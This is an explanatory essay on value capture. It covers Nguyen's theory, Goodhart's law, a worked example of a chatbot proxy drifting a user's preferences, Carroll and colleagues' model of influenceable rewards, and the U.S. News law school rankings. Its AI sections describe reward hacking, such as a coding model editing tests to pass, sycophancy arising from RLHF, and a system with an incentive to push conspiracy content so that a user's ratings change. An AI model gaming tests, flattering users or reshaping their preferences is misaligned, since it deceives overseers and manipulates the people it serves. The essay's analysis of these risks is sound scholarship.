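# When a measure of quality changes what people mean by quality: rankings, self-tracking and AI reward models

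## How a measure can replace the goal it was meant to serve

People often pursue goals that are hard to measure, such as good health, a sound legal education or a helpful answer to a question. To check their progress, they track something easier to measure, such as daily steps, a school's place in a ranking or a rating out of ten. Some later treat the measure as the goal. A person who started counting steps to improve their health may, a few years later, judge each day by the total and no longer ask about their health. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, calls this change value capture.

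The subject matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, using scores that stand in for quality, and many of those scores start from human judgments. A developer who suspects that a score has gone wrong can ask people whether the high-scoring answers are better, but this check works only while those people still judge by something other than the score. Researchers have fairly direct evidence that rankings and tracking devices can change what people want, but the evidence that scores used in AI training can do so is thinner and mostly indirect.

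### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. Most proxies work fairly well as long as nobody is trying hard to raise them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. This happens because a measure can usually rise in several ways, only some of which serve the goal. A teacher under pressure to raise test scores can teach the subject better or drill pupils on the kinds of question in the test. Drilling is quicker, so scores rise faster than understanding and become a worse guide to it than before.

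Reward hacking is machine learning's version of this problem. A system earns a high score in ways its designers did not want and would reject if they saw them. For example, a coding model rewarded for each passing test might edit the tests. Designers who discover this know something has gone wrong, because their idea of working code has not changed.

Sociologists use a broader term, reactivity, for people changing what they do because someone is measuring them. A law school that moves money towards whatever a ranking formula counts is reacting in this sense, even if its dean privately thinks the formula is absurd. Reactivity is a change in behaviour, Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and its goal, and value capture is a change in a person's goal.

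### What counts as value capture

Nguyen sets three conditions for value capture. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or unformed, or is still developing such values. Second, the agent is in a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit expression of some value, usually simplified, standardised or numerical. Third, this expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning about what to do in that area of life. The agent may be a person or a group, and may have adopted the measure willingly or not. The measure may displace a settled value or arrive before the agent has worked one out.

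An earlier version of the definition, in Nguyen's 2020 book on games, ended with a further step: "Our lives get worse" (quoted in White, 2024, *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*). The 2024 version of the definition omits this step, so the harm of capture is no longer part of the term's meaning and has to be argued for.

The word "dominate" excludes several cases from Nguyen's definition of value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after long days at a laptop may sensibly adopt a daily step target, since nobody can consult a full conception of health for every small decision. After some months, that person asks whether the walking has helped and, if it hasn't, drops the target or adds others. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy and doesn't count it as value capture, because the person still judges the target by a richer idea of health. He also excludes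 people who merely take a metric into account. An aspiring immigration lawyer, for example, may know that a degree from a highly ranked school brings influence, and weigh that against the chance to learn activist work elsewhere. Nguyen also excludes borrowing a value and then reworking it, as he did when he learned to hear jazz with a friend's help and went on to love it in his own way.

People can move from controlled use of a measure to capture without noticing. Nguyen gives himself as an example in *Value Capture in Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He entered graduate school to think about the meaning of life, absorbed a status ranking of journals and departments, and found himself writing technical papers that bored him in order to climb it. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in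 those terms. This is his own recollection, and he developed the theory it illustrates. Still, it describes capture, because he reports a change in his sense of what he was trying to do, not just in what he did.

Capture varies in depth. In wholesale capture, people also start to describe their values in terms of the measure. For example, someone who entered a career for joy now says that its point is money. In application capture, people still state the old value but use the measure to decide whether they have met it. Nguyen's example is an academic who says throughout a long career that truth, wisdom and understanding are what matter, but who judges each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common as wholesale capture. It is also harder to find, because this academic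 would give the same answer to a survey about values every year.

A group can narrow its own values with no outsider involved. In a slightly fictionalised episode from Nguyen's university, humanities teachers who wanted to protect their departments from budget cuts agreed to push for 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work and varied intellectual interests, but nobody could see how a changing set of representatives would track those over the years. He uses the term "value swamping" for cases where such targets come to dominate the thinking of the people who helped set them. Large groups face this pressure because they can act together only on targets that all their members can understand and check.

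Whole governments may be open to capture. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's history of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published the ranking with a long report and a warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. This makes the case better evidence of capture than most stories about rankings, in which a higher rank brings money or students. It is still not conclusive, because prestige is also a reward, and a minister can seek it while thinking little of the index.

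### Why capture might cost something

Nguyen bases his argument on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view of how people come to have good values. On this view, people try a goal, live under it for a while, and treat interest or boredom as evidence about whether it suits them, rather than deducing their specific goals from an abstract idea of the good life. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first worked his way up the shared scale of difficulty, as most beginners do. Some climbers thrive on this, but he was miserable. He changed his aim to finding elegant climbs and doing them as delicately as he could, and began to come home restored. The designers of the difficulty scale could not have made that change for him, because it depended on his own experience of climbing. Prospect's 2026 profile *C Thi Nguyen* points out that the story is about metrics in general, since nobody had imposed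 game-like features on his climbing.

Institutions need a different sort of measure, one that lets officials read, compare and add up reports from places they have never seen. Nguyen gives an example from the historian Theodore Porter. English landholders once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Hides were fairer than acres for a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally, but only local people could say how big a hide was in a given place. Centralised governments moved to the acre, which is the same size everywhere but is a much poorer guide to what the land is worth to a family.

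School grades have a similar history. Teachers can tailor written comments to a future nurse or a future journalist, but a grade average leaves out such differences, which is why an admissions officer can sort a whole spreadsheet of applicants by it. A measure has to leave out context and follow fixed rules to be usable in many settings, so people who adopt one as a personal value cannot adjust it. Nguyen gives the same reply to the suggestion that people simply need better metrics. A better institutional metric would still have to work across settings, so it would also be hard to tailor.

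People internalise such measures, instead of only using them at work, partly because numbers are familiar and easy to process, and people tend to believe what they can process easily. Psychologists call this ease cognitive fluency. A numerical goal, like the goal of a game, also leaves people in no doubt about what they are aiming at and how well they have done. And colleagues who share a measure no longer have to explain to one another what they care about, which can be exhausting.

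Nguyen gives good reasons to think that an institution's measure will not closely fit a particular person, but the weak point in his argument is that he does not show that the person would otherwise have found a better one. A novice who has only a vague sense of guilt about exercise may do well to adopt a step target and never revise it. Nguyen allows for such cases, since he does not think value capture is always wrong. He likens it to outsourcing, in which people give up a close fit for efficiency. For vaccination or carbon emissions, he thinks a precise shared target may well be worth the loss of nuance, but he sees much less to gain for fitness, music or family life. He would like a sort of federalism of values, in which people keep some goals at the scale of large institutions and others at the scale of a community or a single life.

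White questions the evidence for value collapse, Nguyen's further idea that people with very explicit values stop attending to experiences that might show them what those values leave out. White argues that Nguyen's claims about attention, on their own, go beyond the empirical support for them, and offers as support an experiment that Anderson and colleagues published in 2011. Participants learned, without realising it, to associate a colour with winning money. In later search tasks, the colour slowed them down even though it had nothing to do with the target. White concedes that the experiment partly conflates value with reward and that its conditions are far from those of life online. It supports the modest claim that past rewards steer attention, but it did not test whether a ranking narrows what an applicant notices about a law school.

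### Measures that people choose knowingly

People buy fitness trackers and sign up for language apps because they expect the points to motivate them. They understand roughly how this works and want it to. Someone who would never open a Spanish textbook after dinner but now practises daily to keep up a score seems to have gained self-control. If that person chose the measure knowingly, it is hard to say who was harmed.

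This objection is strongest against the view that capture is bad because it violates autonomy. Nguyen's position on that view has shifted. In *Value Capture*, the abstract of a talk, Nguyen (2021) said outright that people who internalise metrics damage their own autonomy. Nguyen (2024) calls autonomy the approach he is most undecided about. He explains that an earlier draft built its case on autonomy, but that the case did not hold up against the literature on relational autonomy. That literature, much of it by feminist philosophers, stresses how far even the most self-governing people get their values from others. The article is not quite consistent, however. One footnote claims that trackers significantly undermine the inner deliberation that makes up one kind of autonomy, and its published abstract still describes capture as the outsourcing of "a core process of our autonomy and self-governance".

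Nguyen's main reply does not depend on the point about autonomy. He compares adopting a metric to clicking "accept" on a software licence. The user does consent, but only to the whole package, with no say over individual clauses. If the problem with a measure is that it fits badly, agreeing to it does not make it fit better.

That reply shows that a chosen measure can have a downside, but not that choosing it was a mistake. Someone who sees the downside and accepts it has made the kind of trade that Nguyen allows. The objection is weaker when people drift into valuing the measure itself. Nguyen has heard from many people who put on a tracker to become healthier or happier and realized years later that they had forgotten that aim. They agreed to use steps as a means, but never agreed to care about steps for their own sake. In Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*,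 an interview about his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen worries about this attitude becoming fixed, when people stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them. Martin (2026), in *Book Review* for Board Game Beat, quotes Nguyen on whether readers can get out: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

Philosophers of technology are having a similar argument about AI. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) respond to a critic, Aboodi, who holds that a shift in someone's values through using AI may be a problem if manipulation caused it, but not in itself. They argue that a shift the person does not perceive can alienate them from their own identity, though they describe the evidence for such shifts as emerging. If they are right, whether the person could have noticed the change matters more than who intended it.

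### Two answers and a moving standard

A small calculation shows what goes wrong when a standard changes. Suppose a chatbot user gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and pleasantness a weight of 0.4. The developer's proxy uses weights of 0.2 and 0.8, perhaps because raters noticed a warm tone more reliably than they caught errors. The chatbot can give answer X, which scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for pleasantness, or answer Y, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. The user's rating of X is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the same method gives Y a rating of 0.66. With the proxy's weights, X gets 0.50 and Y gets 0.82, so the proxy favors the answer that the user rates lower.

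| Weights on accuracy and pleasantness | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| The user at first (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| The proxy (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| The user after drift (0.4 and 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.74 |

A system that maximises the proxy gives answer Y. If an auditor asks the user to rate both answers, the user rates Y at 0.66 and the other answer at 0.70, so the auditor records a loss of 0.04. Suppose that, after months of answers like Y, the user's weight on accuracy has drifted to 0.4 and the other weight to 0.6. If the auditor repeats the question about the same two answers, the auditor now records a gain of 0.14. A smaller drift would also have reversed the user's preference, because with these scores it flips as soon as the weight on accuracy falls below five ninths, or about 0.56. Even at 0.4, the user's weights have moved only halfway to the proxy's.

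Goodhart's law describes this case as long as the user's weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy differed from the goal, the system optimised the proxy, and the user got a worse answer. An audit can still detect the loss, so developers can audit more often and use feedback from users to correct the proxy. These remedies stop working once the user's weights have drifted to 0.4 and 0.6. Y then passes the audit, and a system whose proxy is corrected to match the new weights still gives Y. The loss of 0.04 by the user's original weights remains, but the audit no longer shows it. Capture can also happen while a measure is working perfectly. A step counter may count every step correctly, with no cheating by its owner, and the owner may still give up swimming because it earns no steps. Both Goodhart's law and capture begin with a gap between proxy and goal. If the proxy had used 0.6 and 0.4 from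 the start, a user who adopted its weights would have lost nothing.

The two are also easy to confuse, so each case needs a test of whether the standard changed or only the behaviour. People's choices are not enough to show this, because a user may put up with Y to avoid the effort of complaining and still rate X higher when asked. Nguyen makes this distinction for American law schools, where administrators had to chase a magazine's ranking whatever they thought of it, while many applicants seemed to care about the ranking directly. People's stated values are not enough either, since under application capture the user would still say that accuracy comes first while rating answers as though it did not. The strongest evidence is how people judge the same items before and after they encounter the measure, when they have nothing to gain from either verdict.

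### Which standard should count

The auditor in the example has two sets of ratings from one user and no rule for choosing between them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and arrives in a new state, and a fixed reward function *R* assigns a number to the step. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

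Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, one for each cognitive state θ that the person might be in. The state θ includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A policy is optimal with respect to one θ if it maximises the expected sum of *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. The two-answer example is ambiguous because, if θ is the user's pair of weights, the best policy is always to give X under the earlier weights and always to give Y under the later ones.

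Someone has to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step before the model can be used to reach a verdict. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose, three of which are easy to try on the example. Suppose the user asks for *n* answers, and a single answer like Y permanently shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Objective | Weights that evaluate each answer | Total if all are X | Total if all are Y |
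|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The user's weights at the start | 0.70*n* | 0.66*n* |
| Real-time reward | The user's weights when each answer arrives | 0.70*n* | 0.66 + 0.74(*n* − 1) |
| Final reward | The user's weights at the end | 0.70*n* | 0.74*n* |

Under initial reward, the system should always give X. Under real-time reward, the first Y scores slightly lower than X, but later Ys score higher because the user has changed. The totals are tied at 1.40 after two answers, and Y leads by 2.14 to 2.10 after three and stays ahead. Under final reward, Y wins even if the user asks only one question, because the changed user looks back and rates the answer at 0.74.

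Carroll and colleagues give a starker example with the same structure. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who at first rates this at −100 but rates it at +100 after exposure. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward will always show them to him. They also prove more generally that, in simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change if the person's average long-run reward can be higher after it than without it.

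Carroll and colleagues connect these objectives to existing technology. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time case, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that score well on a signal learned from people's judgments. That signal usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on such judgments to give each response a single score. People judge responses after reading them, so a response that sways its reader can be rated higher as a result. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, may arise in this way. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF for language models under a short-sighted objective that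 ignores the future. Their small, constructed examples prove that such failures are possible, but they did not study whether any real annotator's standard had changed.

Siding with the earlier self also has drawbacks, even though it looks like the cautious choice. If the developer first records the user's weights after the drift, a system that maximises initial reward will keep giving Y even after the user goes back to caring about accuracy. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It can also make people miserable. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that faithfully serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one.

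Carroll and colleagues propose allowing only policies that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among those, they would choose one that no other allowed policy improves on for every version. If the user would have had X without the system, Y fails this condition because it scores 0.66 by the earlier weights, while X scores 0.70. An answer Z, as accurate as X and with a pleasantness of 0.6, would pass, scoring 0.78 by the earlier weights and 0.72 by the later ones. Often no such answer exists, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many domains only inaction meets the condition.

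They do not claim to have found the right objective, and they doubt that a definitive one exists. They take some comfort from the fact that people without any theory of the matter can help friends whose preferences change, and do so in ways that most would call acceptable. They also note that the same mathematics can describe different stories, and that the story affects which self's preferences seem to deserve priority. In the two-answer example, one user has drifted to weights of 0.4 and 0.6 because months of flattery have dulled an interest in being right. Another has reached the same weights after finding that a friendly, slightly rough explanation teaches more than an exact one that is impossible to follow. Graders who revise their criteria as they read may resemble either user. Both users have the same numbers before and after, so an auditor could tell them apart only by finding out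 how the change came about.

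## Law school rankings

The American magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked law schools every year since 1990. Applicants consult the ranking, employers use it to screen candidates, and most deans say they dislike it. Nguyen takes his main example of value capture from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who began studying the ranking's effects in 2001. Their research shows in detail how the ranking changed what people did. It is harder to establish that the ranking changed what people wanted, and the evidence differs between the people who run law schools and those who apply.

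### What went into the score

The magazine's first law school ranking, in 1987, was an opinion poll. According to *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007), a report for the council that runs the law school admission test (LSAT), the editors wrote to 183 deans, heard back from 96, and listed the 20 schools that appeared most often in the deans' top tens. Harvard and Yale tied for first, according to Texas Law's *Measuring What Matters* (2025). From 1990 the magazine combined opinion surveys with statistics. From 1992 it graded every accredited law school, so weak law schools could not escape notice as weak business schools could. In other professional fields, including business, it ranked only the top 25 or 50.

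The formula changed little during the years the sociologists studied. The table compares it with the current weights, which come from Above the Law's *All You Need To Know About The 2025 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2025).

| Component | Weight in 2003 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Entering students' test scores and grades, and the acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
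| Graduates' employment and results in the bar exam | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty, spending and library | 15% | 7% |

For the academic part of the reputation score, the magazine asked four people at each school to rate about 185 law schools on a five-point scale. It added up each school's weighted points and rescaled the totals so that the top school had 100. In an example from Sauder and Lancaster (2006), *Do Rankings Matter*, Yale has 22 points and the University of Alabama has 10.4, so Yale's score becomes 100 and Alabama's becomes 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. For most of the period, the magazine numbered the top 50 schools and listed the rest alphabetically within three lower tiers.

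The stated weights are a poor guide to what separated one school from another. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 study by Klein and Hamilton, who found that the median LSAT score of a school's entering class could alone explain 90 percent of the differences in rank. They also cite a website where the law professor Jeffrey Stake let students choose their own weights, and small changes reordered the list. Both findings can be true, because test scores may determine the broad order of the schools while the weights determine smaller differences, such as whether a school ranks 23rd or 28th.

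### How a rank can alter the school it describes

Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* traces the effects of the ranking to two mechanisms. One is commensuration, or turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act as if a rank is true and so help make it true.

A law school that trained public interest lawyers for a poor community and one that trained corporate lawyers were simply different before rankings placed one above the other. An applicant can compare them in seconds because the list leaves out what each school is for. It also leaves out teaching quality, the size of first-year classes and cost, as nearly all law deans complained in a joint letter sent each year to everyone registering for the LSAT.

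A single scale can also make schools look more different than they are. Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the underlying scores for 2000 to 2003 and found that they formed a bell curve, with most schools close together near the middle. The magazine's tier boundaries separated schools in this group that had similar scores. When the University of Pittsburgh's law school fell from the second tier to the third, an editor at the magazine tried to console its dean, Peter Shane, by telling him that it was at the top of the third. Individual ranks were also unstable. Between 1994 and 2003, about 68 percent of the numbered schools changed rank in a typical year, mostly because of differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

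Small differences can then become larger ones if outsiders act on them. An administrator at another school that had fallen to the third tier described a "vicious cycle" in which students and employers turned away because of the tier, leaving the school with weaker students. Sauder and Lancaster tested part of this story with admissions figures from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything about the school that stayed the same, such as its location or its long-standing reputation. For a school in the top 50, they estimated that a rise of one place had these effects:

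| Outcome | Change for each place gained |
|---|---|
| Applications | About 19 more |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above | 0.13 percentage points higher |
| Share of applicants whom the school accepts | 0.20 points lower |
| Share of accepted applicants who enrol | 0.18 points higher |

The University of Wisconsin's law school dropped from 23rd to 43rd in one year. The following year, its applications fell from 1,915 to 1,536, a loss of nearly 20 percent, while the average top-tier school lost 9 percent. The number of applicants scoring 160 or above fell from 614 to 444. Some of this may reflect real changes at Wisconsin that both the magazine and the applicants noticed. But ranks moved so often for trivial reasons that real changes in quality are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

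Sauder and Lancaster also found that a school's later rank rose by about half a place for each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants. They conclude that a fall in rank can lead to further falls, but their estimates suggest that this effect is weak. A school that dropped ten places would lose 1.3 percentage points of high-scoring applicants and, as a result, about 0.6 of a place in later rank. A serious self-reinforcing decline would also have to involve other channels, such as donors, employers and the reputation surveys.

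### Money, work and gaming

Most of the evidence about what happened inside the schools comes from interviews. By 2007 Sauder and Espeland had conducted 140 long interviews with people in and around legal education, including 37 current or former deans, and visited seven schools to compare the accounts of people in different jobs. They also spoke briefly to 93 applicants, and an assistant followed an online bulletin board for applicants from October 2003 to May 2004. Their book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), draws on more than 200 interviews.

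They chose interviewees for variety, not at random, and sought out the few administrators who liked the ranking. Their material is therefore good evidence of how the ranking affects people, but much weaker evidence of how many people it affects in a given way. VanZandt (2017), in *Review of Engines of Anxiety*, adds that they interviewed people from first-tier schools twice as often as people from fourth-tier schools, who may have reacted differently.

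Law school administrators described how rankings had changed their schools' spending and their staff's work. Schools spent more on marketing, including glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey, and shifted scholarships from students who needed the money to students whose test scores would raise the median. Careers staff had once spent their time counselling students and cultivating employers, but now they spent much of it tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs. VanZandt retells the book's story of a careers officer who lost her job after her school fell two places in the rankings.

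Some schools also gamed the numbers. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several methods. Schools encouraged hopeless candidates to apply, then rejected them to look more selective. They kept the entering class small and filled the gaps with transfer students, whose scores did not count in the figures for new entrants. They also gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs in time for the employment count. Gaming raised reported job figures, according to Tamanaha's *Failing Law Schools*. A dozen schools listed placement rates below 70 percent in the 1997 ranking, but by the mid-2000s nearly every school in the top hundred was advertising a rate above 90 percent.

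All of this is reactivity, and much of it also illustrates Goodhart's law, because a placement rate that counts temporary jobs paid for by the school is a worse guide to graduates' prospects. All of it could happen without anyone changing their mind about what makes a good law school.

### Did deans change their standard?

The evidence suggests that most deans were responding to incentives, as Nguyen allows. In 2005, 173 of the 181 deans of accredited schools signed the letter against the ranking, and most of the administrators Sauder and Espeland interviewed thought it did more harm than good. They still acted on it, and one dean explained that ignoring the ranking would be "stupid in a competitive environment" if a fall meant weaker students. This dean still wanted good students and good opportunities for them, and treated a high rank as a way to get both.

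The letter doesn't settle the matter, because people affected by application capture still state their old values. Hiring is a more revealing test. According to VanZandt, Espeland and Sauder found "more than a whiff of hypocrisy" in law faculties, which deplored the ranking and then recruited new teachers only from first-tier schools. Professors who hire this way may have absorbed the ranking's criteria, or they may share an older preference for graduates of Harvard and Yale, which would produce much the same shortlist.

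At least one dean told each entering class to be proud of the school's place in the bottom quartile, because it took chances on students and sent graduates into badly paid public service. To this dean, leaving the fourth tier would have been a sign that something had gone wrong. Other administrators at schools with a distinctive mission felt pressure to compromise it. Nguyen goes further and says Espeland and Sauder found that most schools have abandoned their original missions. The publisher's summary of *Engines of Anxiety* says only that the scramble for rank affected the missions of "many" schools, and the 2007 report emphasises how much the pressure varied with a school's location, leadership and purpose.

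### Did applicants?

Nguyen makes a stronger claim about applicants, which he attributes to Espeland and Sauder. He writes that most applicants assumed they should go to the "best" school they could, and that the best school was the one ranked highest.

The publisher's summary broadly supports this claim. It says that applicants internalise rankings "as expressions of their own abilities and flaws" and often take a rejection from a first-tier school as a personal failure. The word "majority" is harder to justify. The interviews with applicants lasted three to five minutes each and covered the kinds of information they used to decide where to apply, so they are weak evidence of what most applicants valued. The majority in the 2007 report consists of administrators who thought that students put too much emphasis on the ranking. Their view deserves some weight because admissions staff meet many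 applicants, but a student can rely too heavily on a ranking without caring about rank for its own sake.

Nguyen also says that there were no law school rankings before U.S. News, but Sauder and Espeland mention one from the 1970s, in the magazine Change, that covered the top nine schools. This is a minor error, since earlier university rankings were mostly for academics and administrators, and applicants before 1987 had no comparable list.

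The larger difficulty is that applicants had good practical reasons to follow the ranking. One employer told Espeland and Sauder that a school's reputation was a better sign of a person's intelligence than their grades, and federal judges used the ranking when choosing clerks. It made sense for someone who cared only about getting interesting, well-paid work to pick a higher-ranked school. We therefore can't tell from Sauder and Lancaster's estimates whether applicants had adopted the ranking's idea of quality or were following it to help their careers.

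Two accounts from interviews are harder to explain by incentives. An admissions dean recalled advising applicants with weak credentials to consider a school that placed its graduates well. They replied that they would not go to a "fourth quartile" school. If they had cared about the ranking only as a way to get a job, the placement record should have interested them. Another interviewee said some students felt that missing the first tier made them a second-tier student and so "a second-tier person". Employers' preferences may give a student reason to regret a rejection without making the student feel inferior.

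The best evidence of capture in this case is second-hand, because the sociologists heard about the students from staff. It may also show a mistaken belief rather than a change in what students value. Selective schools admit people with higher test scores, so a rejected applicant might conclude that the rank reveals their ability while still wanting the same things from a legal education.

In Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), the columnist David Lat recalls choosing a law school about 30 years ago by picking the highest-ranked school on the U.S. News list that had admitted him. He admits that this was not "a very thoughtful decision-making process". The list certainly dominated his decision, as Nguyen's definition requires, but the school was Yale, which an applicant with carefully considered aims might well have chosen too.

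Applicants may also use a ranking because they are in a hurry. Hickman, an economist at the University of Idaho, studied the magazine's separate ranking of undergraduate colleges and found that applications dropped by 2 to 6 percent just outside the top 50, with no matching drop in quality. The first page of the printed guide ended at fiftieth place. Applicants who cared deeply about rank would have turned the page, so the drop seems to reflect inattention more than concern for rank.

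To settle the question, a study would have to record what applicants wanted from law school before they saw any ranking and ask them again afterwards. Most applicants have grown up with the list and never formed a view without it, so a researcher would have to estimate what they would otherwise have come to care about. Business schools offer a rough comparison, because several magazines rank them and the rankings disagree. In Sauder and Espeland's 30 interviews with business school administrators, deans reported that small changes in rank mattered less and that outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of the results. Applicants who see two lists with different schools at the top have some reason to ask what "best" means.

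### When experts' opinions follow the ranking

The reputation surveys come closer to a before-and-after test, because their organisers ask academics about the same institutions year after year. The survey results also count towards the ranking, so if respondents rate schools partly by their published rank, the magazine is feeding its earlier results back into the score.

Bastedo and Bowman (2010), in *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, looked for this effect in the ranking of undergraduate colleges, for which senior administrators rate other institutions. They used structural equation models, which estimate several connected influences at once. A college's published rank affected its later ratings from these administrators, even after the models accounted for changes in the college's quality and performance and for its earlier reputation.

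A new ranking gives a cleaner test, because at first the raters have no published results to copy. *Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2010) examined the first three years of the Times Higher Education Supplement's world ranking. The first ranking influenced reputation scores in later surveys, but the second had no detectable effect on changes in reputation in the third year. Early reputation scores also failed to predict later changes in rank, which counts against the idea that the experts had merely noticed improvements before the ranking reflected them. Bowman and Bastedo interpret the result as anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it.

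Law schools may be different. Sauder and Lancaster report that a 2001 study by Schmalbeck found that law school reputations were durable, with no sign that a fall in rank lowered a school's reputation score the next year. TaxProf Blog's *Preview Of The 2026-27 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2026) quotes the law professor Derek Muller, who calls the survey scores "notoriously sticky". The scores could be stable because an early ranking set opinions that later rankings barely changed, or because lawyers had settled opinions about law schools long before 1990. Nobody can rerun the first survey without the ranking to find out which explanation is right.

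In an Inside Higher Ed report on Bastedo and Bowman's work, U.S. News maintained that its peer survey scores measure something valuable about the relative merits of schools. They may do so even if past rankings have influenced them. But a critic who wants to check the ranking would naturally ask knowledgeable academics, and their answers are no longer independent of it. Unlike the audit of the chatbot user, this check can fail even if the academics' idea of a good university has not changed, because few of them know much about most of the places they rate, so they rely on published ranks.

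### The case for rankings

Before 1990, applicants relied on guidebooks, pre-law advisers and people they knew, which favoured those who knew lawyers. The magazine complained in an early issue that compact disc players were easier to compare than professional schools, and that some educators liked it that way. One of the few deans who supported the ranking told the sociologists that deans used to "pontificate" about their programmes, and that numbers made it harder to fool people. This dean insisted that the school had the same aims as before and could now measure them.

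The legal scholar Russell Korobkin defended rankings on different grounds. According to Sauder and Lancaster, he argued that a ranking's accuracy matters relatively little and that its main value is in giving the strongest students and the most sought-after employers a common signal for finding each other. If he is right, choosing the highest-ranked school is a sound strategy even for an applicant who thinks the formula is nonsense. His argument is less useful to an applicant who wants something that top employers do not offer, and it does not justify schools' spending on brochures.

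The effect on job figures has been mixed. Schools were competing in the ranking when they reported the inflated placement rates that Tamanaha describes, so publicity alone did not make the figures accurate. Outsiders can now check them more easily. Muller estimates that about three quarters of the information behind the ranking is available in advance from public sources, chiefly the American Bar Association's disclosures, although the magazine does not publish its exact formula for employment. Employment now makes up a third of the score, which gives schools a strong reason to help their graduates find work, as most applicants would want them to do anyway.

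### The withdrawals and the new formula

Espeland and Sauder suggested that law schools could weaken the ranking by refusing to supply data, as dental schools had successfully done. VanZandt thought this was not a real option. When law schools had tried it, U.S. News filled in the missing figures with low estimates, and the schools fell in the ranking.

In November 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Yale and Harvard were pulling out of the rankings, as *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability* recounts. Other leading schools followed. Yale had held first place every year since 1990 and could expect applicants to keep coming whatever the magazine printed, while a school at risk of falling into a lower tier could not. The withdrawals began with the top schools, which fits the view that schools had been cooperating because they would be penalized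 for refusing, not because their leaders believed in the rankings.

U.S. News kept ranking the schools that withdrew, but it changed its method considerably for the 2023 edition. It gave more weight to objective measures and dropped spending per student, which schools did not report to the bar association and could easily manipulate. A 2026 analysis on TaxProf Blog treats the rankings before and after the change as effectively separate systems. From 1990 to 2022, the same 14 schools, which applicants and lawyers called the "T14", filled the top 14 places with three tiny exceptions, but the new formula broke up the group.

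Schools lower on the list moved further. *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* (Tobin, 2024) reports that at least two schools rose 28 places in a single year and another fell 37, though their teaching had probably hardly changed. These jumps could help researchers test whether the list itself guides applicants' choices. If applicants abandoned members of the old T14 as soon as the magazine demoted them, the list must have been guiding them, perhaps through employers. If they kept choosing the same 14 schools, they were attached to an older prestige that the list had recorded and probably strengthened.

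By April 2026 Stanford was alone in first place in the US News rankings, with Yale and the University of Chicago tied for second. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that 157 of the 198 accredited schools answered the magazine's survey, so about a fifth did not. It also cites a poll by the test preparation company Kaplan, in which 58 percent of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some of their prestige over the last couple of years, compared with 51 percent in 2023 and 62 percent in 2025. But Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026) still calls the ranking "highly influential", and Lat says there that losing even one place can affect a school's brand.

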